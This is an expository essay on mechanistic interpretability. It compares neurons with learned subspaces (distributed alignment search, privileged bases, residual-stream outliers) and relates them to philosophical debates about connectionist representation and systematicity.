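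The algorithm under test stores the two inputs in intermediate variables *V*₁ and *V*₂ and then computes "*V*₁ and *V*₂". Suppose *V*₁ is matched to neuron 1 and *V*₂ to neuron 2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, we replace the base's value of *V*₁ with the source's. In the algorithm, *V*₁ becomes true and *V*₂ is already true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, *h*₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while *h*₂ stays at 0.94. The output is −0.26, which means "false".

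The exchange fails because switching *x*₁ on should raise *h*₁ by 0.94 and *h*₂ by 0.34, but copying neuron 1 transfers only the larger increase. Copying neuron 2 instead is worse, with an output of −0.86. Setting *h*₁ to 1.34 forces the answer "true", with an output of 0.48, but no input takes *h*₁ above 0.94, so this is weak evidence about how the network normally works.

Four inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. Exchanging *V*₁ fails only on the pair above, and exchanging *V*₂ also fails on just one pair, so a wrong alignment matches the algorithm 94 percent of the time. Accuracy under intervention needs a baseline, as ordinary accuracy does, and here a network that always answered "false" would match the algorithm 75 percent of the time.

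Now turn the axes by 20 degrees, which has the same effect on the coordinates as rotating every point by −20 degrees. The new coordinates are

*y*₁ = *h*₁ cos 20° + *h*₂ sin 20° and *y*₂ = −*h*₁ sin 20° + *h*₂ cos 20°.

Substituting the formulas for *h*₁ and *h*₂ gives *y*₁ = *x*₁ and *y*₂ = *x*₂. In these coordinates, the base is at (0, 1) and the source is at (1, 1). Replacing the base's *y*₁ with the source's moves the base to (1, 1), and rotating back to the original axes gives the activations (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts. All 16 pairs now match for both variables, so the algorithm describes the network exactly, although neither variable corresponds to a single neuron.

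Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the original failure was spurious, because there was no justification for choosing the neurons as axes. Their conclusion is fair for this network, which is linear. Its hidden layer only recodes the inputs, and the rotation undoes the recoding. The conclusion is less obviously right for networks that apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately.

### Re-carving before grouping

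Matching the algorithm to this network took two steps. The first replaced the variables *h*₁ and *h*₂ with *y*₁ and *y*₂, and the second assigned each new variable to a variable of the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues develop this into a general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025).

This change of variables is called a translation. It maps the joint values of the old variables one-to-one onto the joint values of the new ones, so it loses no information. To find a new variable's mechanism, one converts the new values into old ones, applies the old mechanisms, converts the results into new values and reads off that variable. For the two-neuron network this gives *y*₁ = *x*₁, *y*₂ = *x*₂ and an output of 1.28*y*₁ + 0.60*y*₂ − 1.8. These equations describe the same network in exactly as much detail as the original ones.

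Grouping loses detail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging others, and merging some of the values that remain. Aligning the hand-built equality network requires dropping the second hidden layer, merging neurons 1 and 2 into a single variable, and reducing their many joint activations to "true" and "false".

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a translation as a "recarving" of the system into different variables. They call an algorithm an abstraction-under-translation of a network when it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network, and they regard this as necessary for the network to implement the algorithm. The requirement that variables not overlap therefore still applies, but to the translated system. In the small network, the two variables share both neurons, but each has its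 own coordinate after the rotation.

This needed new theory because an ordinary intervention sets neurons to constants, and setting a rotated coordinate does not. To set *y*₁ to 1 and leave *y*₂ alone, *h*₁ must equal cos 20° − *y*₂ sin 20° and *h*₂ must equal sin 20° + *y*₂ cos 20°. Both values depend on *y*₂, which depends on what the two neurons would otherwise have done. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore allow "interventionals", which are interventions that build a new mechanism out of the old one.

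The definition of an interventional is too broad by itself, since rewriting the whole network would also count as one. A narrower condition is that a set of interventionals must behave like a set of ordinary interventions, which it does when it obeys two laws. First, setting two different variables has the same result in either order. Second, setting one variable twice has the same result as making only the last setting. Setting *y*₁ and *y*₂ obeys both laws. Flipping a true-or-false variable breaks the second, because two flips restore the original value.

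One example doesn't involve rotation. Suppose a single variable holds a whole number, and an operation changes the tens digit to 4 and leaves the other digits unchanged. The operation turns 372 into 342 and 915 into 945, so it doesn't set the variable to a constant. But such operations obey both laws, so the digits behave like separate variables even though one variable holds them all.

The two laws are a precise version of the separability that Bechtel and Richardson associate with localization, and a direction that combines several neurons can satisfy them as well as a single neuron can. But the laws don't determine which ways of redividing the network into parts are reasonable, and matching an algorithm to a network becomes far too easy if the map between them is unrestricted.

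### Learning the rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds the rotation in a trained network by trial and correction. It repeatedly applies the operation from the two-neuron example, which they call a distributed interchange intervention. Let *h*(*b*) be the layer's activations on the base and *h*(*s*) its activations on the source. With a rotation *R*, the new activations are

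*h*\* = *R*⁻¹( *P*₀ *R* *h*(*b*) + *P*₁ *R* *h*(*s*) ).

*P*₁ keeps the rotated coordinates that belong to the variable and sets the others to zero, while *P*₀ keeps all the others. So the formula rotates both sets of activations, takes the variable's coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back. To exchange *k* variables at once, each from its own source *s*ⱼ, one replaces the last term with a sum:

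*h*\* = *R*⁻¹( *P*₀ *R* *h*(*b*) + Σⱼ *P*ⱼ *R* *h*(*s*ⱼ) ).

The subspaces have to be perpendicular to one another, so that no exchange disturbs another.

For each combination of base and sources, the algorithm predicts an answer. DAS adjusts the rotation to minimize

*L*(*R*) = Σ CE( the network's answer after the distributed exchange, the algorithm's answer after the same exchange ),

where the sum runs over combinations of base and sources, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how little probability the network gives to the predicted answer. Gradient descent changes only *R*. The network's weights stay fixed, so the search looks for structure in the network without retraining it.

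Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of exchanges after which the two answers agree. With *N* possible inputs and *k* sources,

IIA = (1/*N*ᵏ⁺¹) Σ [ network's answer = algorithm's answer ],

where the bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. An IIA of 1 on all inputs means that the algorithm and the network respond identically to every exchange of this kind. With lower values, the algorithm is an approximation.

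A rotation can change by small amounts, so gradient descent can improve it gradually. A search over groups of neurons can't use gradient descent this way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimate that trying every group of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds. With DAS, the experimenter still has to propose the algorithm, pick the layer and decide how many dimensions each variable gets.

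### Same or different

In their main experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match (A, A, B, B) or neither does (A, B, C, D), and "false" if only one does (A, B, C, C). Psychologists use such tasks to test whether children and animals can reason about relations between relations. The researchers represented each object by a random vector. The network had three hidden layers and reached 100 percent accuracy, even on objects absent from its training data.

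The study compared three algorithms that might describe the network. The first computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. The second has only the left pair's result as an intermediate variable, and the third has only the identity of the first object. All three always give the right answer, so the network's ordinary behaviour can't show which of them describes it.

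For the algorithm with both relations, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 1, using 8 of 16 dimensions for each relation. The best result in a layer of 32 neurons was 0.99. The corresponding figures for the left relation alone were 0.90 and 0.99, which is consistent with that algorithm being a less detailed version of the one with both relations. IIA for the identity of the first object was never much above chance (0.50). These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation.

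Groups of whole neurons matched much less well. A brute-force search over them reached 0.60 for both relations, and the closest neuron-aligned match, which replaces the learned rotation with the most similar assignment of whole neurons, reached 0.73. But the brute-force search tried only runs of consecutive neurons. The order of neurons in a layer like this is arbitrary, so the search would miss a variable whose neurons were scattered through the layer, and the 0.73 result shows that better groups exist. There are only 12,870 ways to choose eight neurons out of 16, so testing every group was feasible. The experiment shows that rotated subspaces work very well, but it gives weaker evidence that groups of neurons can't.

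The result also depends on the layer. For both relations, the highest IIA in any configuration was 0.67 in layer 2 and 0.53 in layer 3. A likely explanation is that the network has begun to combine the two relations by layer 2, and that by layer 3 only the combined answer is left, so the relations can no longer be exchanged separately. The two relations can thus be localized to a layer, but not to a specific place within it.

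### An entailment variable that came apart

In the other experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues further trained BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 dimensions, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so the fact that people are not playing sitars doesn't entail that they are not playing instruments. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the word in the first sentence entails the word that replaces it, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. If they do, the algorithm reverses the verdict.

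The experimenters looked for these variables in the vector of the special token BERT uses for its final classification. With 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 1.00 in layer 9, so by this measure BERT had an entailment variable there. The same setting gave 0.67 in layer 7 and 0.86 in layer 11.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues then kept the original rotation fixed and learned another within the 256 entailment dimensions, to test whether half of them encoded the identity of one of the two words. This alignment reached an IIA of 0.98. They conclude that the supposed entailment variable was a "data structure" containing the identities of both words.

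A perfect score was possible anyway, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. If the base has "taxi" and "car" and the source has "instruments" and "sitars", copying the whole subspace replaces a pair whose first word entails the second with a pair whose first word doesn't. The answer changes as the algorithm predicts, even if BERT works out the entailment only after layer 9. In the equality network, the same search inside the subspace for the left relation reached only 0.51, so that subspace seems to carry the relation without the objects.

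A high IIA shows that a subspace contains enough information to determine a variable's value, but the subspace may contain more. This matters to a mechanist because a part that stores two words does a different job from one that stores a judgment about them, and it leaves different steps for the rest of the network. A high score also needs to be compared with a control, because DAS can raise IIA above chance in very wide networks even when they are untrained.

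### From small networks to Alpaca

Choosing the number of dimensions by hand becomes impractical in large models. In principle, a layer with 1,024 dimensions needs 1,024 separate searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, solve this with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of each subspace together with the rotation. Each variable *j* gets the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries, *b*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ₊₁, and coordinate *k* gets the weight

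*M*ⱼ(*k*) = σ((*k* − *b*ⱼ)/β) × σ((*b*ⱼ₊₁ − *k*)/β),

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. While β is large, coordinates near a boundary are partly exchanged, so gradient descent can tell which way to move the boundary. As training lowers β towards zero, the steps sharpen until each coordinate is either in or out.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Without training it on the task, they instructed the model to say "yes" only if a price fell between two amounts. For example, with limits of $1.30 and $8.55, the correct answer is "yes" for $3.50 and "no" for $9.50. Alpaca was right about 85 percent of the time.

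Four algorithms could explain this. The first checks the lower limit as a separate step, and the second checks both limits separately. The third computes the midpoint of the range and the price's distance from it, and the fourth stores the two limits as a single interval. For the two algorithms that check limits, IIA was at or above 0.85 in the best positions. IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy because an exchange sometimes corrects an error. For the midpoint and interval algorithms, IIA peaked at about 0.72. A random rotation gives about 0.50 for the algorithms that check limits and 0.60 for the other two, so the gap between the two pairs is larger when measured relative to these baselines.

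The matches again appeared only at particular combinations of layer and token. Wu and colleagues also report that the matches held when the inputs and instructions changed. This matters because a rotation of a layer this size has 16.8 million adjustable numbers and could overfit the examples used to train it.

### Neurons, sparse features and subspaces compared

The original experiments gave DAS an advantage over the neuron search, because only DAS used gradient descent. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that analyse the insides of language models, makes the comparison fairer by using masks learned by gradient descent to select which neurons to exchange. The selected neurons can be anywhere in the layer. *MIB* counts every coordinate of a layer's vector as a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it.

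The same masks can also select from principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, or from the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set, in the hope that each direction represents one intelligible feature. DAS uses the algorithm to construct its directions, whereas these two methods use it only to select among directions they have already found. The crudest option is to exchange the full vector.

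One task is multiple choice. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer, such as fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position. To separate these two variables, the experimenters use a source with different letters and a different right position. Exchanging the position should produce the base's letter at the source's position, while exchanging the answer letter should produce the source's right letter. Another task asks about a city's country, continent or language, and an exchange should change one of these facts without changing the others. A third task is adding two-digit numbers, where the variable is whether a 1 is carried. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, exchanging the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32.

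For Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, IIA in percent was as follows, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What the experimenter exchanges | Position of the answer | City's continent | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| a learned subspace (DAS) | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| selected neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| selected principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
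| selected sparse features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| the full vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best overall. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions that don't line up with neurons are generally better units of analysis than neurons are. They find this unsurprising because only DAS builds its directions for the variable being studied. A group of neurons is itself a subspace, so DAS could have chosen one if nothing better were available. Neurons were still a strong baseline, usually doing better than sparse features and sometimes beating DAS in their best layer. When the variable was the answer to a school science question, for instance, selected neurons in Gemma 2, a smaller model, reached 99 percent and DAS reached 94. The success of rotated subspaces therefore doesn't show that individual neurons lack usable structure.

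In a fourth task, the relevant parts have fairly definite locations in the model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 had identified four attention heads, components that move information between words, as carrying the position and identity of the repeated name. When Mueller and colleagues assigned whole heads to variables, the best arrangement gave three heads to position and one to identity. The algorithm's predictions had mean squared errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. Using learned subspaces within the heads lowered these to 2.20 and 2.08, so localizing the variables in whole heads was only partly right.

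The carried one in addition is the clearest failure. In Gemma 2 no method did better than chance, and in Llama 3.1 the evidence for it was weak. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not add by carrying, or that they represent the carry in a form that no flat subspace can capture. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that do use such a form. These networks were trained to repeat sequences, and in them a direction stands for a symbol and the size of the activity along it stands for the symbol's position. In 2025 the three knew of no comparable case of a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

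Later results on the benchmark suggest that more flexible methods work better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the benchmark, methods that used nonlinear functions were substantially better at locating variables. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses the multiple-choice and city tasks to test MFA, a method that divides activation space into regions and describes the local directions in each. It reports in one place that MFA surpasses supervised methods such as DAS, and in another only that MFA is often competitive with them. It takes its DAS scores from Mueller and colleagues instead of rerunning DAS, so the difference may be partly due to the test conditions. If the advantage holds up, the best match for a variable will sometimes be a region of activation space with its own local axes, which resembles a group of neurons even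 less than a rotated subspace does.

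## Whether neurons have a better claim than directions

A subspace can match a variable well even when no group of neurons does. A mechanist may still prefer neurons, arguing that a neuron is a definite thing in a definite place, while a direction is only a way of describing several neurons at once. Whether that is a good reason depends on what counts as a place in a network that exists as a computer program.

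### Where a neuron is

When a program runs a network, the activations of a layer are a list of numbers, and neuron 7 is the seventh entry. Its position in the list doesn't matter, because if a programmer swaps neurons 7 and 12 along with their weights, the network still computes the same thing. Its physical location doesn't help explain why the network gave a particular answer either, since a chip may store the number in different places on different runs, or compute it for a thousand inputs at once.

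The neuron's position in the computational graph, the diagram that shows which quantities depend on which, stays the same. But this position gives only a rough location. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has the same inputs and feeds the same outputs, so we can tell from the graph only which layer a neuron is in. Only the weights distinguish it from its neighbours.

Some mechanists would object that such a network isn't a mechanism at all, an objection Rabiza sets out in order to answer. By the strict standard Craver defended in 2007, a mechanistic explanation has to describe all the causally relevant parts and operations without gaps. But a deep network is usually an abstract specification that computers simulate with matrix operations, and its neurons don't correspond to physical nodes, except on some neuromorphic chips. A full explanation would need what the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski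 calls an instantiation blueprint, which describes how the hardware carries out the computation.

Rabiza first replies that an explanation with gaps can still be a mechanism sketch, a term he takes from Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver. The functional description of a network constrains any hardware that runs it, because the hardware must have enough independent states to distinguish the values that the algorithm distinguishes. He also replies that a computing system is a functional mechanism. Its purpose is to manipulate values according to rules, and its parts are whatever carries those values, in any medium. Piccinini describes even an unbuilt Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, as having a tape and a processing device with functions of their own. Rabiza grants that hardware sometimes matters, for example when someone runs a large language model on a smartphone.

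These replies are good enough for most questions about why a network answers as it does, but they weaken the case for preferring neurons. If the parts of a network are carriers of values in a mathematically defined system, a neuron is a part because it is a variable in the definition, not because it is a solid object, which on most hardware it isn't. A rotated coordinate is also a variable, in an equally exact definition of the same system. The remaining difference is that the program computes the neurons one by one and never computes the rotated coordinate.

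### Turning the axes of a working network

The two-neuron network that computes whether both inputs are true shows how small that difference can be. Its hidden neurons mix the inputs at an angle of 20 degrees, and its output is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8. Suppose a second network's hidden neurons are the rotated coordinates of the first, so that they copy the inputs, with *g*₁ = *x*₁ and *g*₂ = *x*₂. To keep the output the same, the output weights change from 1 and 1 to cos 20° + sin 20° = 1.28 and cos 20° − sin 20° = 0.60, which makes the output 1.28*g*₁ + 0.60*g*₂ − 1.8.

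| Input | Original's hidden neurons | Twin's hidden neurons | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1.80 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) | −1.20 |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (1, 0) | −0.52 |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) | 0.08 |

The same construction works for any linear stage. If a layer computes *h* = *Wx* and the next stage computes *v*ᵀ*h* + *b*, then for any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *W* with *AW* and *v*ᵀ with *v*ᵀ*A*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because *v*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*AWx* = *v*ᵀ*Wx*.

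Each variable has its own neuron in the twin, but neither does in the original. If having its own neuron is what makes something a part, then the twin has a part for *x*₁ and the original doesn't, even though the two networks give the same output for every input. Infinitely many other networks, one for each angle, also give that output. It would be odd if the explanation of how a network computes its answer depended on which of these networks someone happened to build.

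A mechanist can reply that systems with the same outputs often have different mechanisms, which is why people examine their internals. The twins do respond differently to damage. When both inputs are true, silencing neuron 1 gives −0.52 in the original and −1.20 in the twin. But these are different interventions. Silencing the twin's neuron 1 corresponds to removing the original's activity along the 20-degree direction, which also gives −1.20. Every intervention on one network has such a counterpart in the other. The difference would matter if something regularly disrupted single neurons, as injury does in a brain or random dropout does in training, but nothing does this to the finished two-neuron network.

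The symmetry is also awkward for rotated subspaces, because *A* doesn't have to be a rotation. Let the hidden neurons be *g*₁ = *x*₁ and *g*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂, with output 0.68*g*₁ + 0.60*g*₂ − 1.8. The outputs are again the same, but switching on *x*₁ now moves the layer's activity along (1, 1) and switching on *x*₂ moves it along (0, 1), which are not perpendicular. DAS exchanges activity only along perpendicular directions, so in this network it cannot exactly replace *x*₁ while leaving *x*₂ alone. The input-output function of a linear stage therefore gives no reason to prefer either neurons or perpendicular directions. In each version, the two directions are identified by how the layer's activity moves when one input changes and the other doesn't.

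### What a nonlinearity singles out

The two networks behave differently once both have a nonlinearity that replaces negative activations with zero. On the input (0, 1), the original's first neuron goes from −0.34 to 0, which changes the network's output to −0.86. The twin's neurons are never negative, so its output stays at −1.20. No choice of output weights would make the original reproduce all four of the twin's outputs.

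The construction fails because rotating the axes before applying the nonlinearity gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. With this nonlinearity, one can reorder the neurons or stretch each axis by a positive factor and compensate elsewhere in the network, but one cannot do this for rotations in general. The network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron's value and not to values along other directions, which makes the neurons' axes a privileged basis.

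*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) shows that neurons owe this status to the nonlinearity. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, with activation functions that act along directions other than the neurons' axes. One network had 24 neurons in the layer he studied and 48 privileged directions. To measure alignment, he swept a narrow cone through the planes between privileged directions and counted the activation vectors that fell within it. After training, but not before, the vectors clustered around the privileged directions rather than the neurons' axes. The layer had no activation function immediately before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights.

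The evidence comes from small networks, and Bird chose the rest of the training setup to avoid favouring any axes. In ordinary networks, several influences may compete. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists activation functions, normalisers, initialisers, regularisers and optimisers among the things that can single out directions.

A privileged basis also doesn't guarantee one variable per neuron. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, but the next layer takes weighted sums of the results, so it can read a variable spread over ten neurons as easily as a variable in one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with nonlinear layers to compare pairs of objects, and rotated subspaces still matched its variables much better than groups of neurons did. So neurons have a better claim than directions when we ask how a layer computes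 its values, but they mostly lose that advantage when we ask what later layers use.

### Outliers in the residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain both kinds of space. Each layer uses linear maps to read from and add to a running sum called the residual stream. Inside a layer, a block called the MLP expands the vector it reads into a longer list of neurons, applies a nonlinearity to each, and maps the result back to the stream. By the symmetry argument, the MLP's neurons should be special and the coordinates of the residual stream should not.

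The prediction about the residual stream turned out to be false. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found the same in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values at some point in a test batch. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature would lie along a random direction and spread over all the coordinates, and the coordinates of an activation vector would follow a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which dropped to almost exactly 3 when the researchers measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

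Elhage and colleagues then looked for what was breaking the symmetry. They tested layer normalization, which rescales the vector and depends slightly on the axes, by replacing it with a version that doesn't depend on them. The outliers remained. They also tested the limited precision of computer arithmetic by rotating the axes of the trained model at random and adjusting all the weights to compensate, which is the twin construction carried out on a real language model. The model's loss hardly changed.

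They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as ordinary ones but had no outliers in the stream. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the axes the layers computed with. When each read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared, which suggests that outliers depend on many layers working in the same axes.

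The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimizer. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, using a running record of that weight's gradients, so it depends on the axes in which the program stores the weights. Elhage and colleagues identified it as the cause only provisionally. Caples and Neuhaus tested the idea in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training a model with 12 million parameters on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes. With Adam, kurtosis rose more than 100 points above the bell-curve value. With gradient descent it stayed at about that value, though training took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus call this conclusive. It is strong evidence for small models, where Adam is enough to explain their result, but larger models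 might have a further cause.

The coordinates of the residual stream are thus special because of how people trained the network. They are not special in the way the MLP's neurons are, because the model works equally well after the residual stream is rotated. Researchers call both "privileged", and a forum post, *Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams*, says there is no consensus on what the word should mean. The difference matters to a mechanist because an explanation of how the network came to have its present form has to mention the residual stream's axes, whereas an explanation of how it now produces an answer can use any others.

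### Sparse circuits of neurons

The prediction about the MLP's neurons has held up better. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons partly because they had studied the wrong ones. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after the linear map back to the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on the coordinates individually. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that map.

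One study tested circuits, meaning sets of units in the model, on grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". In the first test, the experimenters fix everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the model should still prefer the right verb as strongly as before. In the second, they fix the circuit instead, and the preference should disappear. In Llama 3.1, circuits made of neurons (MLP activations) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating each unit's contribution, a circuit of around 200 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly. It was as small as any the researchers could build from the features of sparse autoencoders.

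They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

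Individual neurons can therefore make large, recognizable contributions to a computation, but these results don't show that each variable has its own neurons. The automatically generated descriptions link one neuron in the "Dallas" group mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". A small circuit shows that few neurons matter to one behaviour, but those neurons may also matter to many others. Arora and colleagues also didn't compare neurons with subspaces learned by DAS.

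In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, DAS usually beat selected neurons, but that does not settle the question in favor of directions. The comparisons for the multiple-choice, city and addition tasks were made in the residual stream, where single coordinates have the weakest claim. A fairer test would compare neurons and directions inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity.

### Whether a vector contains its components

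The complaint that directions aren't real parts is older than any of these experiments. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by proposing a language of thought, in which complex representations are built from simpler ones and mental processes respond to that structure. They argued that a connectionist model either lacks such structure and cannot explain systematicity, or has it and merely implements a language of thought.

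Smolensky (1990) tried to escape the dilemma with tensor product representations, which put structured symbols into distributed patterns. Each neuron's activation is a sum of products, in which a feature of a filler (such as John) multiplies a feature of the role that it fills (such as the one who loves). Suppose John is the pattern (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1). The lover's role is (1, 1) and the loved one's role is (−1, 1). Four neurons, arranged in a grid, then represent "John loves Mary" like this:

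| | First role feature | Second role feature |
|---|---|---|
| First filler feature | 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2 | 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 |
| Second filler feature | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 |

We can find who loves by multiplying each row by the lover's role, adding the products and dividing by 2. The first row gives (−2 + 4)/2 = 1 and the second gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is John. The same calculation with the other role gives (3, 1), which is Mary. "Mary loves John" is a different pattern, with rows (2, 4) and (−1, 3). All four neurons take part in representing both people.

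Fodor and McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990) that this doesn't work.

1. A process can respond to the constituents of a representation only if the constituents are causes.
2. Only something that actually occurs can be a cause.
3. Whenever a classical complex symbol occurs, its constituents occur too, as the word "John" does whenever someone writes "John loves Mary".
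4. A vector can occur without its components occurring. It is the sum of endlessly many different sets of vectors, and nothing about the vector itself makes one set its real constituents.
5. So no process can respond to the constituents of a tensor product representation.

Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes the condition behind the third premise, that a constituent "is tokened whenever" the complex symbol is tokened. To token a symbol is to produce an instance of it. Aydede points out that Fodor and McLaughlin stipulate this condition, and that they support the link to causation mainly by asking how else a process could respond to structure.

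Van Gelder answered that a representation can have parts in more than one way, and Aydede quotes him contrasting "two very different ways of implementing compositional structure". Classical symbols are concatenative, meaning that the constituents literally appear in the whole. Other schemes are only functionally compositional, meaning that reliable procedures can combine constituents into a whole and recover them from it. A process can use a representation's structure without unpacking it. David Chalmers, for instance, trained a network to turn the compressed pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive version.

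Smolensky conceded more. He held that the constituents are indispensable for explaining what the system does but don't cause it, because the operations that actually take place act on individual neurons. Fodor was not persuaded, and in 1997 he published a sequel, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work*.

Interchange interventions bear on the fourth premise. The ticket network's point (1, 3) is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (−1, 1), but it is also 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), and there are infinitely many other ways to decompose it. These decompositions are equally valid algebraically, but they differ in how they relate to the network's causal structure. When an experimenter exchanges the component along (1, 1), the price changes as it should for a new number of adults, whereas exchanging either neuron's value gives a wrong price.

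They also suggest that Smolensky conceded too much. On James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, one variable causes another if an intervention on the first changes the second. By that standard the number of adults, as the component along a diagonal, causes the price. The component also occurs, in a sense. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that a set of points in state space may carry a content. On this view, "two adults" occurs whenever the layer is at one of the points with that component.

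Fodor and McLaughlin could reject the interventionist account and insist that a cause has to be what does the pushing, which in a network would be the neurons. But a classical symbol in a computer is itself a pattern over many transistors, so they would have to object to constituents sharing elements, not to a constituent involving many of them. The symmetry argument is a problem for that objection. If the two roles have the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the grid is John and the second is Mary. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) treats such localized schemes as special cases of the general method. Rotating the role axes by 45 degrees and lengthening them turns this grid into the earlier one. If the next stage is linear, it can compensate for this change, and the two systems then give the same outputs although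 only one of them contains its constituents in the classical sense. Fodor and McLaughlin's condition distinguishes the systems more sharply if the next stage applies a nonlinearity to each neuron.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky's scheme allows a mind to be systematic without ensuring that it is. The interventions don't answer this objection, because finding the right subspaces in one trained network shows that the network has the structure but doesn't show whether networks of that kind had to acquire it.

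### Overlapping storage and separate beliefs

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more drastic conclusion from overlapping representations. They described a network with 16 input neurons, 4 hidden neurons and one output neuron that learned to judge whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. When they trained another network on the same statements and one more, its weights were different throughout.

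1. In everyday psychology, beliefs are functionally discrete. A person can gain or lose one belief while keeping most others, and one belief can lead to an action while another that would also have supported it stays idle.
2. In a network of this sort, each stored statement depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many statements.
3. So no separate state of the network stores a particular statement, and it makes no sense to ask whether that statement, instead of another, played a role in producing an output.
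4. If human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs as everyday psychology conceives them.

The second half of the first premise is easiest to see in their example of Alice, who has two reasons to go to her office: to talk to her research assistant and to read her e-mail. Everyday psychology allows that she went only for the first reason, even though she had both.

The third premise doesn't always follow from the second. Suppose we halve the four numbers in the tensor product example and use them as connection weights, with rows (−1, 2) and (0.5, 1.5). The cue (1, 1) then produces (1, 2), and the cue (−1, 1) produces (3, 1), so the network has stored two associations that share the same four weights. If we now subtract 0.5 from both weights in the first row and 1 from both in the second, the first cue produces (0, 0) and the second still produces (3, 1). The network has lost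 one association and kept the other, even though every weight changed.

This works because the cues are perpendicular. More generally, if no cue is a weighted sum of the others, one can change the response to one cue and keep the rest. With more cues than dimensions, this is not possible for every cue, because changing the response to some cues also changes the response to others. The network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built passes 16 statements through 4 nonlinear hidden neurons, so it may well have no discrete memories. They accepted that someone might discover discrete states in such networks, but saw no reason to expect it.

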